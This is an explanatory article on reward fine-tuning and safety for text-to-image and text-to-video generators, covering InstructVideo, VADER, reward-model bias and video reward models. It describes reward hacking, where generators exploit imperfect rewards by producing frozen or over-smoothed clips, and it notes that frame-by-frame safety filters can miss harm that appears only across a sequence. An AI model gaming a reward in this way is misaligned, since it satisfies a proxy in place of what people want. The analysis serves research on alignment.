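# Extending alignment objectives from image generation to video generation

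## How image generators are aligned, and what video adds

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are machine-learning models that turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a short video. Stable Diffusion is a widely used image generator, and OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo generate video. Developers first train such a model to imitate a very large collection of captioned pictures or videos, much of it from the web. The trained model has the collection's faults as well as its strengths. It may put four apples in a bowl when the user asked for three, and it may produce explicit or violent imagery, sometimes when the user didn't ask for it. Alignment is the further work of making the output meet stated goals beyond imitation.

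Those goals include quality as people judge it (whether the picture matches the prompt and looks good) and safety (whether the system avoids producing sexual, violent, deceptive or otherwise harmful material). "Alignment" here covers both, and success on one does not imply success on the other. For example, a model tuned to make attractive pictures can still produce a forgery of a real person, and strict filters don't stop a product from drawing hands with six fingers. Researchers developed most of the methods on still images and have since been extending them to video.

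### From noise to a picture, and to a clip

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a clean picture in small steps until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in a partly noisy picture, given the picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's estimate to remove a little of it, producing a clean picture after some tens of steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a coarse-to-fine process, in which structure appears first and detail later.

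Many newer generators use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. The network learns a velocity, meaning the direction and speed to move any partly noisy picture so that it ends up realistic. Lai and colleagues show that both approaches rest on the same mathematics, a learned velocity field that carries noise to data. Below, "diffusion model" refers to either.

Most current video models generate all the frames of a clip together, though a model could in principle generate them one after another. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design. An encoder compresses the clip in space and time into a smaller block of numbers, known as a latent. The model divides this block into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a brief stretch of time. A transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) then denoises all the tokens together,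 with the prompt as a further input, and a decoder expands the clean block into frames. Because the whole clip is denoised at once, a change to the network that improves one frame will usually alter the others as well. Compression keeps the amount of computation manageable, but Li and colleagues note that it also makes fine detail in the timing of a movement harder to reach in later training.

### The objective

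Reward fine-tuning is further training of a finished generator so that its outputs score higher under some measure, the reward. Lai and colleagues give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

- $c$ is a prompt, and $p(c)$ is the distribution from which the developers draw training prompts.
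- $x$ is a finished output, either an image or a video.
- $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the generator, and $\pi_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the generator with those weights produces $x$ for prompt $c$.
- $r(c,x)$ is the reward, a single number for how good $x$ is as an answer to $c$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken here over prompts and over the generator's own outputs.
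- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before the fine-tuning.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the tuned model's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the tuned model comes to favour outputs that the reference would rarely make.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference.

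The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) explains that maximising the reward alone leads to over-optimisation, and that researchers borrowed the KL term from work on language models to keep the generator close to its starting point. Without this term, training tends to find outputs that score well without being what people want, a failure known as reward hacking. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, so implementations usually compare the generator with its starting version one denoising step at a time.

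The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see. For each prompt, the best possible tuned model is

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(c)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Take two pictures that the reference model is equally likely to produce, one scoring a single point higher than the other. With $\beta=1$ the tuned model produces the better one about 2.7 times as often. With $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000, and the model has all but given up the alternative. Lai and colleagues accordingly associate a small $\beta$ with lost diversity, instability and reward hacking, and a large one with limited gains.

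The formula also multiplies the reference probability, so an output that the reference model never produces still has zero probability, however high its reward. This matters more for video than for images, because a generator that almost never shows water pouring correctly gives a training method few good samples to learn from.

Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, sort the main methods of optimisation into three families:

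- Gradients through the reward: when the reward is itself a neural network, a program can calculate backwards through it and through the denoising steps to find how each weight of the generator affects the score, and adjust the weights directly.
- Reinforcement learning: the method treats each denoising step as an action and the score of the finished output as the payoff, and makes high-scoring sequences of steps more likely.
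- Preference pairs: direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two outputs for one prompt, with a label for the better one, and shifts probability towards the better one without a separate reward model in the training loop.

Following the reward model's gradients is fast, but the generator can overfit to the reward model's errors if training runs too long. Reinforcement learning gets only one score at the end of a long chain of steps, which makes its updates noisy. A fixed set of preference pairs can become outdated, since the tuned model may no longer produce anything like the outputs that people compared.

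### An image reward model: HPSv2

The reward has to come from somewhere, and people are too slow to score every sample during training. Developers therefore collect human comparisons once and train a reward model to predict them. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built one that later work on both images and video reused. They employed 57 contractors, 50 of them to label and seven to check, and none with special training in art. For the training set, a labeller saw four images for the same prompt and ranked them by how well they matched the prompt and how attractive they were. A ranking of four images contains six pairwise comparisons, so 107,515 such groups gave 430,060 images and 645,090 comparisons. (The paper's abstract speaks of 433,760 "pairs" of images, and others have repeated this. The figure is the number of individual images, test set included.)

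The model, HPSv2, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image fits a text. If the two images in a pair get scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, HPSv2 predicts that a person prefers the first with probability $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the labels. On its own test set, HPSv2 picked the preferred image 83.3% of the time, compared with 65.1% for CLIP before fine-tuning. Two people agreed with each other 78.1% of the time on the same set.

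That result is good, but it overstates how useful the model is for fine-tuning. On the test set of an earlier reward model, where all the images came from Stable Diffusion, HPSv2 scored 65.7%, and two people agreed only 65.3% of the time. Preferences are much clearer between images from a strong generator and a weak one than between images of similar quality. Fine-tuning mostly requires ranking images of similar quality, since they all come from one generator.

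Reward models also become outdated. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data for its predecessor, HPSv2, include no images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0 and no high-quality photographs to mark the top of the scale. HPSv3 uses 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images and a stronger underlying network.

Neither a high score nor a good fit to human taste is much evidence of harmlessness. Wu and colleagues removed prompts that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe, then ran the rest through a stricter checker. This was a sensible way to protect paid labellers, but it left HPSv2 with little harmful imagery to learn from. The annotators for *ImageReward* (2023), a reward model trained on 136,892 compared pairs, did rate harmlessness separately from prompt match and fidelity. But they then ranked the images in a single order of preference, in which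 good composition can outweigh a safety defect.

### The usual safety constraints

Safety work on image generators has mostly relied on measures outside the reward. The earliest of these apply to the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the risks and safeguards of its image product, describes filtering that reduces personal information and classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive material. A model trained on few examples of something usually draws it badly. However, filtering so much data will miss some material, and a generator can combine harmless elements into a harmful image.

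The next safeguard is to filter prompts and outputs. OpenAI's system refuses some requests before they reach the image generator. A separate monitor, a model trained to reason about intent and policy, then checks the text and any uploaded images and can block the request. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it, because an innocuous prompt can still produce an explicit picture. These layers operate outside the generator, so they work much the same with any kind of model, and OpenAI has kept the same foundations through several versions of the product.

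The remaining measure, concept removal, changes the generator itself. Developers train the model further until it no longer renders a particular thing, such as nudity or a named person, even when a user explicitly asks for it. This is most useful when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the filters. The training may also make the model worse at rendering related concepts.

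Lamba and colleagues distinguish methods that treat safety as an explicit constraint from those that treat it as one preference among others. If harm only lowers the reward, a harmful image can still score well by looking good enough. A filter that blocks harmful images prevents this trade-off.

### What video adds

Given the prompt "a woman in a red coat pours water from a jug into a glass and hands it to a boy", an image generator has to produce one moment, with the woman, the coat, the tilted jug and a plausible stream of water. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames, and it can fail even if every frame is an excellent picture.

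The events have an order. The jug must tilt before the water flows, and the glass must fill before the boy takes it. An image reward has no information about this. Suppose a developer scores each frame with a model such as HPSv2 and takes the average,

$$R=\frac{1}{192}\sum_{i=1}^{192} r(c,x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th frame. Shuffling the frames leaves $R$ exactly as it was. So does playing the clip backwards.

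The average also doesn't measure motion. The clip with the highest possible $R$ consists of 192 copies of the single best-scoring frame, so if training on such a reward affects motion at all, it favours stillness. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstructVideo*, found that densely applied image rewards degraded the continuity of motion. According to Li and colleagues, pretrained video generators already often produce static scenes or very small movements, since less movement means fewer visible errors.

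A video must also be physically plausible, meaning that the events it shows match how the physical world behaves. In a still, the stream of water only has to look right, but in the clip the level in the jug has to fall as the level in the glass rises, and the glass must not pass through the boy's fingers. Judging frames one at a time will miss some of these errors, because they are relations between frames.

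The woman must also look like the same person throughout the clip. Her face and the buttons on her coat should stay the same when she turns her head or the boy stands in front of her. Small errors accumulate over a clip, and the resulting gradual change is called identity drift. Preventing it conflicts with the demand for motion, because a frozen clip is perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues list such conflicts between stability and expressiveness among the main difficulties in aligning video models.

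Some video generators also produce sound. The splash has to start when the water reaches the glass, and if the woman speaks, her lips must match the words. Sound also adds safety problems, since a voice can imitate a real person and harmful speech can accompany harmless video.

All of this takes more computation and labelling time per sample for video. For example, if an encoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, a 1280 by 720 image becomes a grid of 160 by 90 positions, and an eight-second clip at the same resolution becomes 48 such grids. If the transformer compares every position with every other, the clip needs about 2,300 times as many comparisons as the image. Reward fine-tuning multiplies the computation further because it has to generate complete samples. Yuan and colleagues contrast the single pass through the network in a pre-training update with 50 denoising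 steps for a reward update. Human labelling also takes longer, since a labeller can compare two images at a glance but needs sixteen seconds to watch two of these clips once.

Finally, harm can appear in the sequence of frames without appearing in any single frame, which is called temporal risk. If the jug were a bottle of bleach, visible only in the first second, one frame would show a bottle in a kitchen and another would show a boy drinking from a glass. An image classifier would have no reason to block either frame, but the sequence would show a poisoning. A filter that samples one frame per second would examine eight of the 192 frames and might miss the bottle, but examining all 192 separately would not solve the problem either. The video safeguards in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* check audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene as well as prompts and output frames. A description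 can, at least in principle, preserve the order of events, which is lost when frames are checked separately.

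## InstructVideo: fine-tuning a video model with an image reward

In December 2023, developers had several reward models for images but no dedicated one for video. Yuan and colleagues, mainly at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, built InstructVideo to test whether an image reward could be used instead. They reasoned that a good video consists of good frames and smooth motion, and that the image reward model HPSv2 could at least score the frames. InstructVideo is the earliest entry in the table of preference- and reward-based video methods in Li and colleagues' survey. Most of its design addresses the computation required to train through a long chain of denoising steps and the harm that frame-by-frame scoring does to motion.

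InstructVideo fine-tuned ModelScopeT2V, a public text-to-video model that produces 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 900 captioned clips, about 20 for each of 45 animal species. The clips came from WebVid10M, a collection of web videos already used to train ModelScopeT2V, and were not filtered for quality. Fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps on four A100 GPUs.

### Fine-tuning as editing

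The obvious way to make a reward update is to generate a whole clip from pure noise and score it. InstructVideo starts from a real clip instead. One update goes as follows:

1. The encoder compresses a training clip into a latent $z$.
2. The program adds noise to the latent, enough to destroy the detail but not all of the structure.
3. The generator removes the noise again, guided by the clip's caption.
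4. The decoder turns the result into frames, and HPSv2 scores a few of them against the caption.
5. The program calculates how each trainable weight affected the score and adjusts the weights to raise it.

The noisy latent at level $t$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises from 1 to 1,000. Generation does not visit all 1,000 levels. It takes 20 larger steps, spaced 50 levels apart. The group set the amount of noise, $\tau$, to 0.6, so the program corrupts the clip to the twelfth of those 20 steps (level 551) and runs 12 denoising steps back.

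This saves 40% of the computation, but starting from a partly corrupted real video probably matters just as much. Such a video already contains some plausible structure and movement, which training on the reward can do little to spoil. Yuan and colleagues also tried other values of $\tau$. Between 0.1 and 0.5, more noise led to higher peak scores, but scores fell sharply after long training, which they attribute to the model having too little freedom to change the clip. From 0.6 to 0.9, the score rose more slowly per hour of training. The finished model still generates videos from text alone, starting from pure noise.

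InstructVideo also restricts which weights can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to selected layers. If a layer's weights form a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA replaces it with $W+BA$, where $B$ is $m \times k$ and $A$ is $k \times n$. InstructVideo uses $k=4$, so a 1,024 by 1,024 layer has 8,192 trainable weights instead of the 1,048,576 in full training. The whole model has 1.58 million trainable weights and 1,347 million frozen ones.

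Working backwards through 12 denoising steps would mean storing the intermediate results of all 12. InstructVideo follows DRaFT, an earlier method for images, and goes back through the last step only. Let $z_{\text{last}}$ be the latent that enters the last step, $z_0$ the finished latent, $x$ the decoded clip and $R$ its reward. The update treats $z_{\text{last}}$ as a constant and uses

$$\nabla_\theta R\;\approx\;\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_0}\cdot\left.\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial\theta}\right|_{z_{\text{last}}\ \text{fixed}}$$

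The first factor gives, for every pixel of every scored frame, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter or darker. The other two factors translate these values into changes in the weights $\theta$. The same network performs all the denoising steps, so adjusting the weights for the last step also changes the earlier ones.

InstructVideo's loss has no KL term to keep the generator near its starting point, so training relies on the small number of trainable weights, the real clips and early stopping to do this. Early stopping is necessary because, as Yuan and colleagues found, the score could keep rising beyond 20,000 steps while the videos got worse.

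### Why frame scores damage motion

The group did not publish measurements of how much dense frame scores damaged motion in their first experiments. A small example shows how strongly averaging such scores can favour still videos.

Suppose HPSv2 scores four successive frames 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.28. The clip's average is 0.28, whatever the order of the frames. A generator that repeats the third frame four times produces a still video with a higher reward of 0.30. That 0.02 increase is large for HPSv2, almost equal to InstructVideo's entire gain of 0.021 on its animal prompts. A higher score alone is therefore no evidence that a fine-tuned model makes better frames rather than more similar ones.

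A frozen clip is where such a reward would lead if training ran to the end. Well before that, another fault is likely. With an average over $N$ frames, the derivative of the reward with respect to frame $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial r(c,x_i)}{\partial x_i}$$

and no other frame appears on the right-hand side. The update pushes each frame towards a better picture for the caption $c$, whatever is happening in the frames beside it. A dog's ear may sharpen into one shape in one frame and a slightly different shape in the next. Yuan and colleagues did see twitching shapes and jittering colours in some of their trial versions, which fits this account better than it fits freezing. They add that the weights responsible for appearance and for movement are intertwined, so that once motion degrades the individual frames usually follow.

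InstructVideo's remedy has two parts. The first, Segmental Video Reward (SegVR), divides the 16 frames into four segments, draws one frame at random from each and averages the four scores. This reduces the computation needed for scoring and leaves twelve frames without a direct gradient from the reward in a given update. Each frame is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected value of SegVR is exactly the average over all 16 frames. SegVR therefore favours the same videos as that average, and a frozen clip still scores highest.

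SegVR with a plain average was the version that twitched. The group therefore added Temporally Attenuated Reward (TAR), which multiplies each score by a weight that falls off with distance from the middle of the clip:

$$R=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{-\lambda\,|g_i-8|}\;r(c,x_{g_i})$$

Here $g_i$ is the number of the frame drawn from segment $i$, counting from 0 to 15, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the draw gives frames 2, 6, 9 and 13, their distances from the middle are 6, 2, 1 and 5, and their weights are 0.002, 0.135, 0.368 and 0.007. Frames 6 and 9 carry about 98% of the total weight, and frame 9 alone carries 72%. In effect the HPSv2 reward depends on one or two frames near the centre, and the generator's pre-training determines how the rest of the clip connects to them. The weights also shrink the whole signal, in this draw to about an eighth of a plain average.

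TAR also leaves the underlying incentive in place. All its weights are positive, so the reward is still highest when every frame equals the best one. SegVR and TAR weaken that incentive enough that a short training run can end before much harm occurs. The group's tests of $\lambda$ are consistent with this. At 0.5, where the outer frames count for more, the score dropped steeply during training, and when it later recovered the videos were worse. At 2, the signal from the outer frames became too faint to be useful. The direct evidence that SegVR and TAR preserve motion is thin. It consists of frames from an example clip of a white dog walking in a park, which deteriorated when the group removed either of them.

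### The results

Yuan and colleagues compared InstructVideo with three methods from image generation, adding SegVR and TAR to each. DDPO applies reinforcement learning to the denoising steps. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains a generator to imitate samples in proportion to their scores. DRaFT uses reward gradients, as InstructVideo does, but starts from pure noise. The table gives average HPSv2 scores for prompts about the 45 training species, six new species, and other subjects.

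| Generator | Training species | New animals | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScopeT2V, 20 denoising steps | 0.2506 | 0.2502 | 0.2557 |
| ModelScopeT2V, 50 denoising steps | 0.2542 | 0.2541 | 0.2610 |
| DDPO | 0.2511 | 0.2524 | 0.2564 |
| RWR | 0.2550 | 0.2517 | 0.2625 |
| DRaFT | 0.2584 | 0.2561 | 0.2644 |
| InstructVideo | 0.2717 | 0.2645 | 0.2682 |

All the fine-tuned models generated with 20 steps. DDPO did worse than the original model does with 50 steps. Both DDPO and RWR stopped improving after about 11 hours of training, while the two methods that use gradients started more slowly and then overtook them. The gap between DRaFT and InstructVideo is the best evidence for starting from real clips, since that is the main difference between them. InstructVideo still leads the base model on subjects other than animals, by 0.013 compared with 0.021 on the training species.

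HPSv2 supplied both the training signal and the test score, which weakens this comparison. HPSv2 also scored only four still frames per clip, so none of these numbers measure motion.

The human study is small but provides better evidence. Two people with research experience in generative models compared pairs of videos for 100 prompts. They preferred InstructVideo's visual quality to the base model's in 75.5% of comparisons, preferred the base model's in 9.0%, and called the rest ties. They preferred InstructVideo to DRaFT in 76.0% of comparisons and DRaFT in 13.5%. When they judged how well the videos matched the text, InstructVideo beat the base model in 28.5% of comparisons, lost in 14.5%, and tied in 57.0%. The annotators judged sharpness, aesthetic appeal and smoothness together as quality, so a much prettier clip could win despite slightly worse motion. It is fair to conclude that an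 image reward made these videos look better, but the study did not test separately whether they moved as well as before.

Many clips in WebVid10M carry watermarks, and ModelScopeT2V had learned to reproduce them. As an unintended side effect of reward fine-tuning, the watermarks gradually faded from its videos.

### VADER: gradients from image and video models

*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) introduces VADER, which also uses reward gradients but doesn't need real clips. It needs only prompts, or starting images for a model that animates them, so developers can use it for tasks for which nobody has collected suitable videos. The generator makes a clip from noise, a reward model scores it, and the gradient goes back through the last denoising step into LoRA weights.

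Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that gradients provide more feedback per sample. In reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO, each clip yields one number. A gradient has an entry for every colour value of every pixel, or about 3.1 million entries for a clip of ModelScopeT2V's size. When they trained DDPO and VADER for 100 steps each at increasing resolutions, VADER's lead widened as the clips got larger. However, using gradients requires a differentiable reward, meaning that small changes in the pixels must produce calculable changes in the score. Neural networks usually meet this requirement, but pass-or-fail rules do not.

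Memory is the other obstacle, because the calculation has to store intermediate results for all the frames it scores. To reduce memory use, VADER combines LoRA and the one-step limit with several other measures. It stores the frozen weights at half precision, recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them, and for long clips moves part of the stored data from the GPU to main memory. It also decodes and scores only a random subset of the frames, much as SegVR does. The experiments took 12 hours on average on two GPUs with 48 GB each, and the published code can run on one GPU with 16 GB.

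VADER's rewards came from a wide range of existing networks:

- HPSv2 and PickScore, a similar model trained on 584,000 human preferences, score how well each frame suits the prompt.
- An aesthetic predictor, trained on 176,000 human ratings of images, gives each frame a mark from 1 to 10.
- YOLOS, an object detector, served to remove things. The reward is one minus its confidence that the frame contains, for instance, a book.
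- VideoMAE classifies the action in a whole clip, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the requested action.
- V-JEPA predicts hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts, and the reward is higher when its error is smaller.

On training prompts, the aesthetic score rose from 4.61 to 7.31, the HPSv2 score from 0.25 to 0.33, and the probability of the requested action from 0.14 to 0.79. DDPO and a version of DPO barely changed the aesthetic and HPSv2 scores. The gains held on prompts outside the training set, with an aesthetic score of 7.12 and an HPSv2 score of 0.32. In an Amazon Mechanical Turk study with 100 responses per question, people preferred a model tuned with HPSv2 to the original ModelScopeT2V 79% of the time for quality and 61% for its match to the text.

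Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge the frozen-frame problem, writing that a reward computed on single images could collapse a video into identical or disconnected frames. They report that this did not happen and suggest that pre-training keeps the generator away from such solutions. That is plausible for runs this short, but they report no measurement of motion. Their HPSv2 gain of 0.08 is also nearly four times InstructVideo's, though on different prompts, so the problem had more chance to appear.

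A network that takes in the whole clip does not necessarily reward motion either. For the prompt "a person eating donuts", VideoMAE often classified the original model's clips as baking cookies. After fine-tuning, the person's face was more prominent and the doughnuts had colourful sprinkles, which made them easier to tell from cookies, so the classifier's score rose largely because of how things looked. Prabhudesai and colleagues used V-JEPA to extend the clips of Stable Video Diffusion, an image-to-video model, to three times their length by feeding the last frame back in as the next starting picture. Errors built up without fine-tuning, and a teddy bear lost its shape, but the fine-tuned model's examples stayed coherent. However, a clip in which little happens is also easy to predict, so the V-JEPA reward can also rise at the expense of movement.

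### What replaced these methods

The results from 2023 and 2024 are now dated. Current generators produce more and larger frames than ModelScopeT2V's sixteen small ones, and the later entries in Li and colleagues' table mostly concern newer models such as Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo. Dedicated video reward models, which score motion separately from appearance, have largely taken over the role that HPSv2 played in InstructVideo. Many developers now optimise without a differentiable reward, using either preference pairs or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for one prompt.

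Reward gradients are still used for narrower goals. Li and colleagues describe IPRO, which keeps a face recognisable by sending the gradient of a face-recognition reward through the final denoising steps. Unlike InstructVideo, it includes a KL penalty against the base model. The 2023 InstructVideo paper also identified over-smoothing, a problem that better rewards have reduced but not removed. Li and colleagues still list over-smoothed motion among the ways a video model can exploit a coarse reward, and human labellers can introduce their own bias towards slow motion.

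### Social bias from image preferences

The fading watermarks were a harmless case of a reward model passing on a preference that nobody had specified. A reward model can also pass on preferences about people. If the labellers of an image dataset chose pictures of men slightly more often for some activity, a reward model can learn this, and a video generator tuned on that reward may then show more men.

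Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced this chain from the labels to the videos. Their prompts describe "a person" doing one of 42 activities, such as baking, fishing or reading, in a short fixed setting. Of these prompts, 42 state no ethnicity, 294 name one of seven ethnic groups, and none states a gender. Each model generated ten clips per prompt. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of every clip, and the majority label was used. On 400 clips, the correlation between these labels and human annotators' labels was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

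The evidence of gender bias is modest at the first stage, where people label image pairs. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, HPSv2's labellers favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. PickScore's labellers favoured women for 11 of 18, but a split at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The reward models show a clearer difference. Cai and colleagues generated images of men and women doing the same things, then scored them against captions that did not mention gender. The original HPSv2 scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average. CLIP, before any training on preferences, scored images of women slightly higher (0.07). HPSv2.1, a later version trained on unreleased data, and PickScore also favored women slightly, but on average not significantly more than CLIP did.

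For the last link, the group fine-tuned one video generator, a faster version of VideoCrafter2, separately with each reward:

| Video model | Clips showing men | Same gender label in all frames | Same ethnicity label in all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward fine-tuning | 90% | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Tuned with HPSv2 | 96% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 94.1% | 75.6% |

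The paper gives gender as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, which the first column converts to percentages. The generator already showed men nine times out of ten. The reward that favoured men increased their share, and the other two reduced it substantially. A further experiment makes it more convincing that the rewards caused these changes. Cai and colleagues built two artificial reward models from the same pictures, one trained always to prefer the man and the other always to prefer the woman. The first raised the share of men to 98%, and the second lowered it to 65%, still a majority.

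The ethnicity results are harder to interpret because the published scores don't fit their definition. A group's score should be its share of the clips minus one seventh, so it can't fall below −0.14, yet some scores are as low as −0.43. In each row, the scores of the groups that appear add up to zero, which suggests that the calculation subtracted an equal share among those groups instead. This changes the conclusion about tuning with HPSv2.1, which lowered the score for White people from 0.64 to 0.43. Cai and colleagues count this as an improvement in balance, but the number of groups that appeared also fell, from four to two. If the scores are converted back to shares on this basis, White people went from about 89% of clips to 93%, and Black and East Asian people, together about 3% before tuning, disappeared. The paper's separate diversity index also fell, from 0.14 to 0.10, which is consistent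 with this reading.

The last two columns of the table show how often a clip keeps the same label from its first frame to its last. Cai and colleagues conclude that alignment makes biased portrayals steadier and, in some cases, more frequent. A polished, consistent stereotype may be harder to notice as a fault than a face that flickers. But part of the change is ordinary temporal consistency, which developers want, and a clip with less movement would also score higher on this measure.

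The finding is weak for InstructVideo itself. Its clips showed men about 76% of the time, against 74% for ModelScopeT2V, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only three of the 14 measures that Cai and colleagues tested on this pair changed significantly. Another model, T2V-Turbo, was tuned with a combination of HPSv2.1 and two models that score how well a video matches its text. Its share of men rose from 88% to 92%, although HPSv2.1 alone had the opposite effect in the controlled experiment. Evidently, the bias of one reward model is not enough to predict the effect of a mixture of rewards.

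Cai and colleagues use equal shares as a diagnostic baseline and don't claim that every activity should show them. They recommend that developers consult the communities concerned before choosing a target. Their labels allow only two genders and seven ethnic groups. Models assign these labels from appearance and may have biases of their own. The controlled experiments used a single training method, a one-step form of distillation with image rewards, so the size of these shifts under reinforcement learning, or under a reward trained on video, is still unknown.

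## VideoReward: a reward model trained on judgements of video

HPSv2 could only score frames, because the people who labelled its data had only compared pictures. To score movement, developers needed judgements from people who had watched videos. He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoScore*, made one of the first large collections. They gathered 33,600 clips from 11 video generators, most of them about two seconds long, and hired 20 raters, mainly graduate students. The raters marked each clip as bad, average or good on five aspects:

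- Visual quality: sharpness, resolution, brightness and colour.
- Temporal consistency: whether objects and people keep their appearance.
- Dynamic degree: how much changes during the clip.
- Text-to-video alignment: whether the clip matches the prompt.
- Factual consistency: whether the content agrees with common sense and known facts.

Expert raters later raised some of the best clips to a fourth mark, "perfect". The group also added 4,000 real clips and gave them perfect marks on every aspect without having anyone rate them.

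In a trial on 100 clips, raters gave the same mark 91% of the time for dynamic degree but only 57% of the time for text alignment. In the main round, each rater handled 1,000 to 2,000 clips. That works out to roughly one rater per clip, so most labels reflect a single person's judgement.

The group fine-tuned VideoScore, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, to predict these marks. On 760 held-out clips, its rank correlation with the reference marks averaged 0.77, while GPT-4o, prompted to give the same marks, reached 0.23. Eighty of the clips were real videos that automatically received top marks, which may have made the test easier. He and colleagues also tested a common automatic measure, the similarity of neighbouring frames. Its correlation with human marks was 0.29 for temporal consistency and −0.34 for dynamic degree. Using frame similarity as a reward would therefore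 reward stillness, much as averaged image scores do.

### Who compared what

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that reward models trained on such short, rough clips would misjudge newer generators. Several of the researchers worked at Kuaishou, the company behind the Kling video generator. The team collected 16,000 prompts and used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos, each three to six seconds long. They then formed 182,000 pairs of videos made from the same prompt by different generators.

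Professional annotators compared the pairs after training with written guidelines and reference examples. Three people judged each pair independently, and a further reviewer settled disagreements. For each pair they gave three separate answers, each of which could be "A", "B" or "tie":

- Visual quality covers what a viewer could judge from still frames, such as clarity, detail and plausible anatomy.
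- Motion quality covers stability between frames, natural movement and the amount of movement. The guidelines tell annotators to mark down still scenes.
- Text alignment covers whether the subjects, actions, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt.

Separate answers preserve information that a single overall choice loses. If an annotator prefers a sharp clip with a stiff walk to a blurred clip with a natural one, an overall label doesn't show that sharpness was the reason, and the reward model may learn to favour the stiff walk. InstructVideo's human study had this weakness. Each separate answer still covers a whole clip, so it can't show when in the clip a fault occurs. DenseDPO later addressed this with labels for short segments.

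Safety is one of the criteria under visual quality, so a single score covers both sharpness and harmlessness. Annotators also flagged unsafe videos, and the researchers removed them from the dataset, so the reward model, like HPSv2, had little harmful material to learn from.

### From comparisons to scores

VideoReward is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. It takes in two frames per second, or about ten from a five-second clip, so it can miss a flicker that falls between frames. It gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment.

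Liu and colleagues placed the markers for visual and motion quality after the video but before the prompt. Each position in this kind of model can use only what comes before it, so the prompt can't influence those two scores. The marker for text alignment comes after the prompt. With a single marker at the end, the same video could receive different visual scores for different prompts.

To turn comparisons into scores, the group started from the Bradley–Terry model, which HPSv2 also uses. It gives the probability that a person prefers video A to video B as $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$. Scores of $r_A=2$ and $r_B=1$ give 73%, as do scores of 7 and 6, because only the difference matters. The remaining 27% is the probability that the person prefers B, so the model assigns no probability to a tie.

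Liu and colleagues therefore used an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a number $\theta$, greater than 1, that controls how readily people call a tie:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

The paper prints a different denominator for the first probability, apparently by mistake, since its three probabilities don't add up to one. The group set $\theta$ to 5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model now predicts A with probability 35%, B with 7% and a tie with 58%. If A scores 4 and B still scores 1, the probability of A rises to 80%.

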